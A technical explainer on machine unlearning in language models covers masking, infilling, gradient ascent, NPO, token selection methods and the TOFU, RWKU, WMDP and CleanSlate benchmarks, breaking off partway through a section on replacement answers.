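# Masking and infilling methods for removing or replacing knowledge in language models

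## How masking and infilling can change what a model knows

Masking and infilling methods change what a language model knows by hiding part of its training material and controlling what the model learns in its place. *Masking* means hiding something from the model or from its training signal: a word in the text, the penalty for predicting that word badly, an update to the model's parameters, or a parameter itself. *Infilling* means predicting missing words from the text on both sides of a gap. To make a model forget a fact, a developer can blank out the words that express it, have a model fill the gap with something harmless, and train on the result.

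People want to remove knowledge from language models because the models memorise parts of their training text, including phone numbers, passages of copyrighted books and material that could help someone build a weapon. The sure remedy is to delete the offending text and train again from the start, but this takes a great deal of computing. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) puts one such retraining at about 900 days on an A100 processor, compared with roughly a thousandth of a day for a few corrective updates to the existing model. The search for corrections that work as well as retraining but need much less computing is called *machine unlearning*.

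### Predicting the next word and predicting a hidden one

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. In the invented sentence "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul", we count each of the six words as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

Most chat systems use next-token models, which generate text from left to right by predicting each token from those before it. At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training loss, called *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, summed over the text.

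$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.8 after "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", that position adds 0.22 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. In training by gradient descent, each step computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. After enough steps on this sentence, or on others that state the same fact, "Seoul" becomes the model's most probable answer.

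Masked-token prediction uses the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took the idea from the cloze test of 1953, in which people fill in blanks, and trained on it a model that set new records on eleven language tasks. Their procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. It puts a blank symbol in 80% of those, a random token in 10%, and leaves the last 10% as they were, because the blank symbol never turns up when the model is later put to work and training on nothing else would leave it badly prepared. The loss is again cross-entropy, but only over the set $M$ of chosen positions, with the altered text $\tilde{x}$ as the input:

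$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Next-token and masked-token prediction are nearly the same task for the last word of the example, since nothing follows "Seoul". But a next-token model has to predict the name "Ji-Yeon" with no context, while a masked-token model can use "was born in Seoul". Masked diffusion models, which write an answer by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps, train on an objective related to masked-token prediction.

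BERT's loss scores each blank separately, so two blanks in a row can come out as halves of two different names. Infilling a *span*, a run of consecutive tokens from position $a$ to position $b$, avoids this if each new token also depends on the ones already filled in:

$$L_{\text{infill}} = -\sum_{t=a}^{b} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<a},\; x_{>b},\; x_a,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A next-token model can also learn to fill a gap using the text on both sides, if the developer moves the text after the gap to the front. That later text helps the filler fit the passage, but it can also reveal the fact the developer is trying to erase. For example, if the sentence continues with "the South Korean capital", the missing city is almost certainly Seoul.

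### Four places to put a mask

Hiding "Seoul" *in the input* turns the sentence into "Ji-Yeon Park was born in ___". If "Seoul" is still the training target, the model learns the fact anyway, as in BERT's training, where the model learns to predict the hidden word. An input mask helps with forgetting only if the developer also removes or replaces the target. Developers can also hide the name and see how the model completes "___ was born in". That completion isn't about anyone in particular, so it is one candidate for what the model should output about Ji-Yeon Park after treatment.

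*Loss masking* leaves the word in the text and strikes it from the sum. Each position gets a factor $m_t$ of 1 or 0:

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With $m_t = 0$ at "Seoul", this sentence does not train the model to produce the city's name, though the word still serves as context for later tokens. Loss masking is routine. In *TOFU*, for example, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions and answers about invented authors and computed the loss only on the answer tokens. Loss masking cannot undo what a model has already learned, but it can restrict an unlearning update to "Seoul" by setting $m_t = 1$ there and 0 at the other five positions.

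*Gradient masking* keeps the word and its loss but blocks the resulting update for chosen parameters. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, a training step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

This gives the developer some control over where a fact is added or removed. The hard part is choosing $m$. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common guide is the size of the gradient on the text to be forgotten, on the assumption that the parameters with the largest gradients have the most influence on that text.

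A mask can also set chosen *weights*, the model's trained numbers, to zero: $\theta' = m \odot \theta$. This takes effect at once and needs no further training. Qiu and colleagues describe one such method, selective pruning, which scores each neuron by comparing its activity on the unwanted text with its activity on other text. The damage to other knowledge depends on how much else the model used the deleted weights for. If the weights behind "Seoul" also help the model place other Koreans in other cities, it loses those answers too.

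### Suppression, removal and replacement

A model that has stopped answering "Seoul" may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it. *Suppression* keeps the knowledge out of the model's outputs, for example by instructing the model to deny all knowledge of Ji-Yeon Park or training it to reply "I don't know". *Removal* also requires that nothing remain in the weights from which someone could easily recover the fact.

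The difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters in practice. Some methods freeze the original model and train only a small added module to do the unlearning. As Qiu and colleagues point out, anyone who can switch the module off gets the old answers back. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on facts about famous people and found that fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts could still elicit knowledge that seemed to be gone. Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and filters what users can ask. It offers little protection once the weights are public, because outsiders can then retrain the model to try to recover the knowledge.

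*Replacement* substitutes a new fact for the old one, so that the model outputs "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Lima". Qiu and colleagues distinguish model editing, where the desired new answer is known in advance, from unlearning, which need not supply one. Replacement is the natural aim when a fact is out of date. It is an odd result for a private person who wants to disappear from the model, since the model now outputs a false statement about her. Many unlearning methods still train on substitute answers to displace the true one, but the substitute may only hide the original fact without removing it.

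### What a model without the text would say

Unlearning is usually considered successful if the treated model behaves like one trained without the unwanted data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) formalize this standard in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They divide the training data into a *forget set*, which contains the content to be removed, and a *retain set*, which contains everything else. The *retrained reference* is a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers can sometimes train this model, but otherwise it remains hypothetical.

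After removal, the model should assign "Seoul" the same probability as the retrained reference does. This may be well above zero, because a model whose training data never mentioned Ji-Yeon Park can still infer that the name is Korean and predict the biggest Korean city.

To measure how far two models differ on such a question, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the same words $w$ it is

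$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Suppose that only two answers are possible, Seoul and Busan, and that the retrained reference gives each a probability of 0.5. The original model, which has learned the fact, gives Seoul 0.9 and Busan 0.1. The divergence of the original from the reference is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If a crude treatment lowers Seoul to 0.01 and raises Busan to 0.99, the divergence becomes 1.61. By this measure, the treated model is about three times as far from the reference as the original model, and the very low probability it gives Seoul is itself a clue that Seoul is the right answer. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric, so swapping the distributions in the first calculation gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

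For a large commercial model, the retrained reference is too expensive to produce, and outsiders don't have the training data. The reference can also be hard to define. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks how a model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician. News stories, books and casual messages all mention that he is one, so it is unclear which documents belong in the forget set, and several quite different answers from the retrained reference would be equally plausible. The standard works best for obscure facts from known documents, such as a birthplace that appears in one biography.

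### Gradient ascent and two successors

The simplest way to make a model unlearn a sentence is *gradient ascent*, which keeps the ordinary next-token loss but reverses the direction of the update, so that each step raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. Jang and colleagues applied it to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and passages of 200 tokens. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never been trained on. They found little or no damage on thirteen tests of general ability, but forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial harm. They could reduce this harm by forgetting the passages in smaller batches, one after another.

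Their criterion for "forgotten" mattered because the loss gives no point at which to stop. Ordinary training pushes the loss towards zero, and the push weakens as the loss gets close. Gradient ascent can push the loss up without limit, because a probability can always be smaller, and the push grows stronger as the word is forgotten. The push on the correct word's score, just before the model turns scores into probabilities, is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. While the model still gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1. Once that probability has fallen to 0.01 and "Seoul" is nearly forgotten, the push is 0.99.

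The other source of damage is that the loss covers every token. Five of the six terms in the example sentence's loss have nothing to do with Seoul, so gradient ascent also makes "was", "born" and "in" less likely, and these words appear in other people's biographies too. Much of a typical forget set is similarly irrelevant to the target knowledge, which Qiu and colleagues give as one reason simple methods impair general ability.

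The results on TOFU's invented authors support this. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth update and then moved sharply away from it, a pattern they call *catastrophic collapse*. Adding a second loss that keeps the model accurate on the retain set slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Maini and colleagues tested that combination and another that penalised KL divergence from the original model on the retain set. After two passes through the forget set, a model trained the second way began an answer about an author's career plans sensibly, then repeated the word "running". Jang and colleagues probably had better results partly because they used few passages and stopped training once the model had forgotten them.

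Zhang and colleagues proposed *negative preference optimization* (NPO), which multiplies each gradient-ascent update by a weight that fades as the answer disappears. With $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability before treatment and $\beta$ for a setting that controls how quickly the weight fades, the weight is

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

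Negative preference optimization (NPO) scales each gradient-ascent update by a weight that starts at 1 and, for $\beta = 1$, falls to 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as likely as it was. On the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that stayed statistically close to a model retrained without the forgotten data and kept most of the model's general ability. Some of that stability comes from weaker removal, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

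*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the activations for forget-set tokens towards one fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set tokens as they were in the original model. RMU updates only three neighbouring layers, which amounts to masking the gradients of all the others. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) instead used a vector that represented truthfulness, and the treated models became more truthful as they unlearned, so the choice of vector has effects beyond forgetting.

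### Three test sets and two scores

TOFU uses invented facts so that unlearning can be compared with a retrained reference model. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In their first attempt, most of the authors had birth years in the 1970s and many book titles contained "echoes" or "whispers". A model could have guessed these details, so they fixed attributes such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. A researcher trains a model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Training a reference model on only the remaining authors takes little compute. Questions about real authors and world facts test whether unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field, and the survey by Qiu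 and colleagues supports this, listing 31 papers that use TOFU, 17 that use WMDP and three that use RWKU. TOFU's weakness is that the model learns the invented facts in one short, late round of training, whereas it may have learned a real fact from thousands of documents.

RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, instead uses 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. It supplies only the name of each person to forget, with no forget set or retain set. One option is to have the model write passages about the person and use those as the forget set. The 13,131 test prompts consist of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, such as role play. The team kept only questions that the open model LLaMA3 8B could answer before unlearning. Another 11,379 prompts cover closely related people and things that the model should still know. There is no reference model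 retrained without the data to be forgotten.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests dangerous knowledge rather than knowledge about individuals. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry from specialists. They report 4,157 questions, while Qiu and colleagues report 3,668. The questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, because publishing the information itself would defeat the purpose. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that a model could combine what it knows. Random guessing scores 25% on four-choice questions, so an unlearned model should score near that.

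WMDP is multiple choice, so it is scored by the share of correct answers. For written answers, the most common score is *ROUGE-L recall*. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct answer, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul" and the model writes "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Busan", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83. If the model writes only "Seoul", which is correct, the score is 0.17, so low values are hard to interpret without a baseline. On TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on the benchmark's fictional authors and 0.98 afterward, so a score near 0.36 is a better sign of forgetting than a score of zero.

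*Answer probability* measures how likely the model is to produce the correct answer $a$ to the question $q$, whatever it actually writes. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so TOFU uses $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Unlike ROUGE-L recall, this score can show that the correct answer is still almost as likely as before, even though a wrong answer has become slightly more likely. But like ROUGE-L recall, it counts every word in the answer, not just the ones that state the fact. If the model gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.01 and each of the five words before it 0.95, the score is still 0.44.

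## Choosing which words to mask

When a developer unlearns a whole document, the loss applies to every word, although only a few words state the fact. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues give an example of the resulting damage in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (AAAI 2026). They used NPO to make a model forget 5% of TOFU's invented authors, then asked it to name a novel by Evelyn Desmet, an author it was not meant to forget. The correct answer is a full sentence naming "Crimson Horizon". The treated model replied "The Last Refuge", so it no longer gave the right title or answered in a full sentence.

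Loss masking can confine the unlearning loss to the words that state the fact, but the developer first has to find them.

### One answer, word by word

TOFU includes a question about the city and country where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Zhou and colleagues sorted the nine words of the answer into unwanted and general words twice, once by asking GPT-4 to pick out the unwanted ones and once with a prediction test using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

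| Word | What it contributes | GPT-4 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil | name, repeated from the question | general | unwanted |
| Mahfouz | name, repeated from the question | general | unwanted |
| Al-Kuwaiti | name, repeated from the question | general | unwanted |
| was | grammar | general | general |
| born | repeated from the question | general | general |
| in | grammar | general | general |
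| Kuwait | the fact | unwanted | unwanted |
| City | the fact | unwanted | unwanted |
| Kuwait | the fact | unwanted | unwanted |

GPT-4's labels are better here because anyone who asks the question already knows the name. But GPT-4 labels "Al-Kuwaiti" as general, and a model can guess the country from it because it means "the Kuwaiti". A model retrained without this author could make the same guess, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

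### Improbable words and annotated spans

An early selective method, SeUL, comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*. It applies gradient ascent only inside chosen spans, so the loss mask $m_t$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The quick way of finding the spans uses the probabilities $p_0$ that the model gave before unlearning:

$$m_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \log p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t}) < \alpha$$

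Wang and colleagues assume that private details are rare in the training data and that the model therefore assigns them low probability. The threshold $\alpha$ can be the average log-probability of the tokens in the passage. The method also selects any token between two chosen ones, then joins neighbouring chosen tokens into spans.

This assumption can fail for the facts that a model has memorised. Suppose a model has memorised Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace and gives the six words of "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul" the probabilities 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The average log-probability is −1.66, equivalent to a probability of about 0.19. Only "Ji-Yeon" falls below that, so the rule selects her given name but not "Seoul". If the developer computes the probabilities earlier in training, when "Seoul" still has a probability of 0.1, the rule selects it too.

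The slower way is to show ChatGPT a few examples and have it mark the sensitive spans in a passage. ChatGPT then scores each span 0, 1 or 2 without seeing the passage, and the developer drops the spans that score 0.

Wang and colleagues compared both methods with two human annotators, who marked 3.1% of the text in 50 passages. The probability rule marked 13.7% of the text and covered 72.0% of the annotators' spans, while ChatGPT marked 9.5% and covered 75.1%. A standard tool for recognising names of people, places and organisations marked 8.9% but covered only 5.3% of the annotators' spans, so names are a poor guide to what is private.

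They also proposed two scores that ignore harmless words. *Sensitive memorization accuracy* is the share of tokens inside sensitive spans that the model ranks first when given the true text before them:

$$\text{S-MA} = \frac{\text{sensitive tokens that the model ranks first}}{\text{all sensitive tokens}}$$

*Sensitive extraction likelihood* measures the overlap between the original passage and the model's continuations from each point in it, counting only runs of tokens that include at least part of a sensitive span.

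For the main test, they unlearned 32 passages at once and compared SeUL, using the probability rule, with the whole-passage gradient ascent of Jang and colleagues. Both methods stopped at the same forgetting thresholds. On Llama-2-7B, sensitive memorization accuracy fell from 58.2% to 12.3% with SeUL and to 22.3% with whole-passage ascent. Average accuracy on eight classification tests fell from 56.9% to 53.6% with SeUL and to 52.1% with whole-passage ascent. Perplexity on dialogue, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, rose from 9.0 to 16.3 with SeUL and to 21.0 with whole-passage ascent. On Mistral-7B, SeUL did slightly worse than whole-passage ascent on one of the two dialogue measures.

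Choosing better spans further limited the rise in dialogue perplexity. On the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, whole-passage ascent raised perplexity from 43.6 to 539.1. SeUL raised it to 179.8 with the probability rule and to 102.4 with ChatGPT's spans.

Selecting specific words also protects against a malicious deletion request. Someone could plant common knowledge in their own data and then ask for all of it to be forgotten. Wang and colleagues simulated this by adding a sentence about Donald Trump being the 45th US president to every passage. The model could still complete "Trump is the 45th" correctly after SeUL, but not after whole-passage ascent.

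### Weights from a classifier

A weight between 0 and 1 can replace the yes-or-no choice. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Pluggable Gradient Ascent for Knowledge Unlearning in Language Models*, take the weights from an existing classifier, such as one that detects toxic language. At each position they list the model's five most probable next tokens and add the actual token if it is missing. They append each candidate to the text so far and run the classifier on the result. The actual token's share of the classifier's scores $w$ becomes its weight:

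$$\hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{w(x_t)}{\sum_i w(x_t^{i})}\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the example sentence "You are just like a fool", the last word gets a weight of 0.57 and each other word gets 0.08 or 0.09. A constant factor inside a logarithm has no effect on the gradient, so in practice the weight has to multiply the token's loss.

They tested the method on versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that they had pretrained to produce toxic text or personal data. With 32 sequences to forget, adding the weights improved only slightly on plain gradient ascent. For toxic text, average classification accuracy after unlearning was 38.95% with weights and 38.84% without. For personal data, it was 39.18% with weights and 38.48% without, down from 41.67% before unlearning. The model trained with plain ascent had also forgotten more of the personal data when training stopped, which may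 explain part of that gap. The weights mattered more with larger forget sets. As the number of toxic sequences grew, plain ascent made the model's outputs worse, while the weighted version made them less toxic.

### Hiding a word to see whether it matters

Zhou and colleagues' framework, *Targeted Information Forgetting*, uses masked-token prediction as a selection test. They hide one word of the answer at a time and have DistilBERT predict it from the question and the rest of the answer:

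$$\text{word } w_i \text{ is general if } \operatorname{DistilBERT}(\text{question, answer without } w_i) = w_i$$

Any other word counts as unwanted. In the birthplace example, DistilBERT fills the first gap with "Idi" instead of "Basil", so the name goes on the unwanted list. The rule has an advantage over SeUL's because DistilBERT was not trained on text about TOFU's invented authors, so its predictions reflect only general knowledge. The rule is less reliable for real people, because DistilBERT might well guess a famous person's birthplace, and the rule would then protect the fact the developer wants to remove.

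GPT-4's labels gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability than DistilBERT's. However, the samples in one test, on the Harry Potter books, were about 175,000 words long, too long for GPT-4's input.

Accurate labels did not prevent most of the damage. On the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors, NPO reduced a combined score of the model's remaining abilities by 86%, from 0.76 to 0.11. (Zhou and colleagues apparently ran it without the retain loss that had kept it stable in earlier tests.) Restricting NPO to the words GPT-4 marked as unwanted still reduced the score by 74%. The loss on the general words rose during training even though the unlearning loss no longer covered them. All the words depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes "Kuwait" less likely can also change the probability of "born". Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loss that keeps the general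 words likely and replaced NPO's loss with one that lowers only the unwanted words' scores. With both changes, the model kept 70% of its abilities after forgetting 10% of the authors.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide words in the question instead. They mask all its nouns and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p(x_i \mid \text{question}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{question without nouns})\right|$$

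Wu and Zhou combine this change with the model's uncertainty at that position, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and select the highest-scoring tokens. If hiding "Ji-Yeon Park" in the question lowers the probability of "Seoul" from 0.9 to 0.02, its log-probability changes by 3.8, while that of a word like "in" barely changes. But an answer that repeats her name has the same problem as in the DistilBERT test, because the name becomes very hard to predict once it is missing from the question and may score higher than the city. Wu and Zhou report better forgetting and less damage than whole-sequence methods on TOFU and WMDP, across three models.

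### Learning the weights during unlearning

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define an unwanted token by what it costs to forget it. Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss on the retain set, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_i(\theta)$ the forgetting loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value that loss can take. The *retain conflict* of the token is

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \left[\,R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\right]$$

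The conflict is small if some model can suppress the token and still predict the retain set well. It should be small for "Seoul", because few other texts use that word in that place, and large for "was".

Calculating the conflict directly would require a separate training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train the model and the token weights $z_i$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\; R(\theta) + \sum_i z_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

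A fixed share of the weights must equal 1, since otherwise the training could select every token or none. Yüce and colleagues prove that the best solution picks only unwanted tokens if these are cleanly separated from the other tokens and the share is not set too high. The assumption of clean separation is the weak point of the argument. A large enough model could learn to avoid "was" after "Ji-Yeon Park" and nowhere else, and then the conflict would be small even for "was". Yüce and colleagues accept that the separation may hold only approximately in natural language.

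Each token's weight is $z_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the model's internal activation at that token, $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. All the token weights start at one half. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating $w$.

To check the weights, they treated Zhou and colleagues' labels as correct and measured how often an unwanted token ranks above a general one. Random ranking gives 50%. The learned weights scored 75%, compared with 67–68% for the best of the other rules and between 54% and 63% for SeUL's probability rule.

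They also reran other selection rules with Llama-3.2-1B on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors. A language model judged the answers to reworded questions. In the table, "forgetting" is the percentage drop in the judge's score on the forget set, taking the worst case among the rewordings. "Damage" is the drop on the retain set, and "net" is the difference between the two.

| Tokens that receive the loss | Forgetting | Damage | Net |
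|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable tokens (SeUL's rule) | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| Tokens on which two helper language models differ | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Tokens on which two word-count models differ | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| Nouns | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| All tokens, with a loss that fades | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Learned weights, with a loss that fades | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Correct labels, with gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
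| Correct labels, with a loss that fades | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

The last two rows use the same labels but differ by 47 points, so even a perfect choice of words achieves little with a poor loss. This effect also makes the rules harder to compare, since several of them were used with different losses.

The advantage of learned weights over whole-sequence methods depends on the method. On the same task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned weights scored a net 91.7 and NPO scored 43.0. But RMU, which Yüce and colleagues tuned more carefully than earlier studies had, reached 85.9 without choosing tokens. On a batch of ten famous people from RWKU, learned weights scored 58.7 and NPO scored 8.5. Each result comes from a single run, and the gains were weaker on very small forget sets, which give the scorer little to learn from.

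### Masking entities to teach facts

Research on teaching models facts also suggests which words matter. Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023), in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, trained T5-small, a model that learns by filling in masked spans, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They compared three ways of choosing what to hide. One masked 15% of the text at random. Another masked the same amount but took named entities first. The third masked groups of words that occur together more often than chance would predict, as measured by *pointwise mutual information*. For two words $a$ and $b$ this is

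$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Each model was then trained to answer questions and tested on other questions about the same passages. A model without the extra masked training got 51.2% exactly right. Random masking raised this to 53.5%, correlated spans to 55.8% and entities to 56.1%. Random masking probably helped less because it creates gaps that the model can fill from the neighbouring words. After "the united", it can guess "states" without learning anything about the rest of the passage.

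A span selected for deletion should cover the whole expression. If it covers only part of a name, the remaining words may give the name away. The experiment does not show that masking entities removes facts, because the model was still trained to predict the hidden words. Reversing the loss on the same words would not necessarily undo the learning either, because a model may have learned the fact from many other passages too.

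### A missed alias and an over-wide span

Suppose the forget set contains "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul. She left the South Korean capital at six." If the selector marks only "Seoul", the unlearning loss does not apply to "the South Korean capital". The model may then fail to answer "Where was Ji-Yeon Park born?" but still answer "Which capital did she leave as a child?" In that case, accuracy drops on questions that use the original wording but stays high on reworded ones, so testing only the original wording would overstate how much the model has forgotten.

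In the rerun by Yüce and colleagues, the noun rule nearly matched the learned weights on an easily computed score tied to the original wording, at 0.712 against 0.717. On reworded questions, it produced less than half as much forgetting, though its different loss may explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues' method, with a retain loss added, shows a similar pattern on a benchmark of news articles. The model's score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 56.3 to 29.4, but its score for answering questions about them fell only from 63.7 to 54.7. A model retrained without the articles scored 31.7 on those questions.

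SeUL's sensitive-span scores count only the spans that ChatGPT found, so they can't show whether it missed an alias. Any expression it missed may be left out of both the training and the evaluation. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that hiding up to about 30% of the forget data left unlearning largely unaffected, perhaps because the remaining text supplied the same information. But an alias that the selector misses in every document is more harmful than a random gap.

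By contrast, if the selector marks too wide a span, such as the whole sentence, the loss also makes the model less likely to produce "was born in", which lowers scores on the retain set and on general ability. In the rerun, the rule based on word counts did the most damage to the retain set, at 15.8%. Wide spans were also common in SeUL. Roughly five-sixths of the text selected by its probability rule lay outside the spans that people had marked, as estimated from the share of text the rule marked and the share of human spans it covered.

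Scores for whole answers can make this error look like success. In the earlier example, only the probability of "Seoul" fell to 0.01, and the answer's probability was still 0.44. If unlearning lowers the probability of all six words to 0.01, the answer's probability also falls to 0.01, although the model has forgotten no more about Ji-Yeon Park.

### Choosing the documents

All these methods assume that the developer already has the text to forget. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the lyrics, but not every web page from which the model learned them. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs and 50 books for studying how to choose the text to forget. A passage counts as extractable if a model given 100 characters of a work assigns the next 100 characters a probability of at least 0.001.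 In each test, the developer tries to suppress 50 works, and the model should still be able to recite the others and answer questions about all the works.

Forget sets built by searching the training data for exact matches to the lyrics or text gave weak results. Averaged over six models, unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, removed 21.6% of the extractable passages in the requested works and 26.2% of those in the other works. Jha and colleagues then built forget sets directly from the passages used in the evaluation, which a real developer could not do. This suppressed 99.4% of the requested passages but also 86.3% of the others. Scores on six general tests fell by an average of 5.5 points, and one Llama model lost 37.6 points on a reasoning test.

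The weak suppression was partly due to SimNPO. On three of the models, SimNPO removed 7.9% of the requested passages when used with the exact-match sets. UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions after lowering the probability of the memorised words, removed 84.5% with the same sets. But UNDIAL also removed 79.0% of the passages from works that nobody had asked to suppress, and no combination in the study was selective.

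One reason is that the text of a song spreads far beyond lyrics sites. Jha and colleagues found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents, and their examples of stray copies include a Python file and a restaurant review. Songs also borrow from older text. A song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so it overlaps with training data older than the song. A search for official copies misses much of this material, and a broader search brings in text that other works share. Another possible reason is that training on many recited passages weakens recitation in general. The results with UNDIAL fit that explanation, since accuracy on questions about the works fell by only about two points.

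The original text may not be the best choice for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that synthetic textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces failures to a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has memorised. Memorised facts that the set omits can survive, and training on facts the model never memorised can damage it needlessly. The proposed remedy, CONFS, builds a forget set that matches what the model has memorised, without access to the training data. It represents this content as simple facts about people and things, such as a person's birthplace, so it would need extending to handle a long narrative.

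## Producing a replacement and training it into the model

Once the developer has chosen the words to forget, the model needs something else to predict in their place. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of a word such as "Seoul" without specifying a replacement, so that probability can shift to any other word, including nonsense. Providing a replacement specifies which word should become more likely.

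### Four kinds of replacement

A *generic continuation* is what the model would write about a person who wasn't in its training data, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in a small town". It tends to be fluent, because it usually comes from a language model's predictions, but it can be false. After training on generic continuations, one Llama-2 model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

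The replacement can be a *false but plausible fact*, such as "Lima" for a person's hometown, which reads fluently. The false answers need to vary, because if the developer uses "Lima" for every forgotten person, that answer reveals whose data was removed.

A *refusal*, such as "I don't know", avoids false statements about Ji-Yeon Park, but it often hides the fact without removing it. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, trained Llama-2-7B to prefer refusals when asked about 5% of the fictional authors in TOFU. With a retain loss added, the model's written answers had a ROUGE-L overlap of 36.6% with the correct ones, slightly below the retrained reference's 39.6%. But the treated model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 87.1%, compared with 14.6% for the reference, so anyone who can read its probabilities could recover much of the hidden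 information.

A *corrected fact* is the right replacement when the training text was wrong. If Ji-Yeon Park was really born in Busan, the model should say so confidently. Leakage matters less here because the old answer is an error, not a secret, but the model can still repeat the error when someone words the question differently.

### Generic predictions in "Who's Harry Potter?"

The use of generic continuations for unlearning goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). Eldan and Russinovich tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They rejected gradient ascent partly because it damages ordinary language and provides no good alternative answer. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely next word.

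They instead used two methods to estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict at each position, then combined the results.

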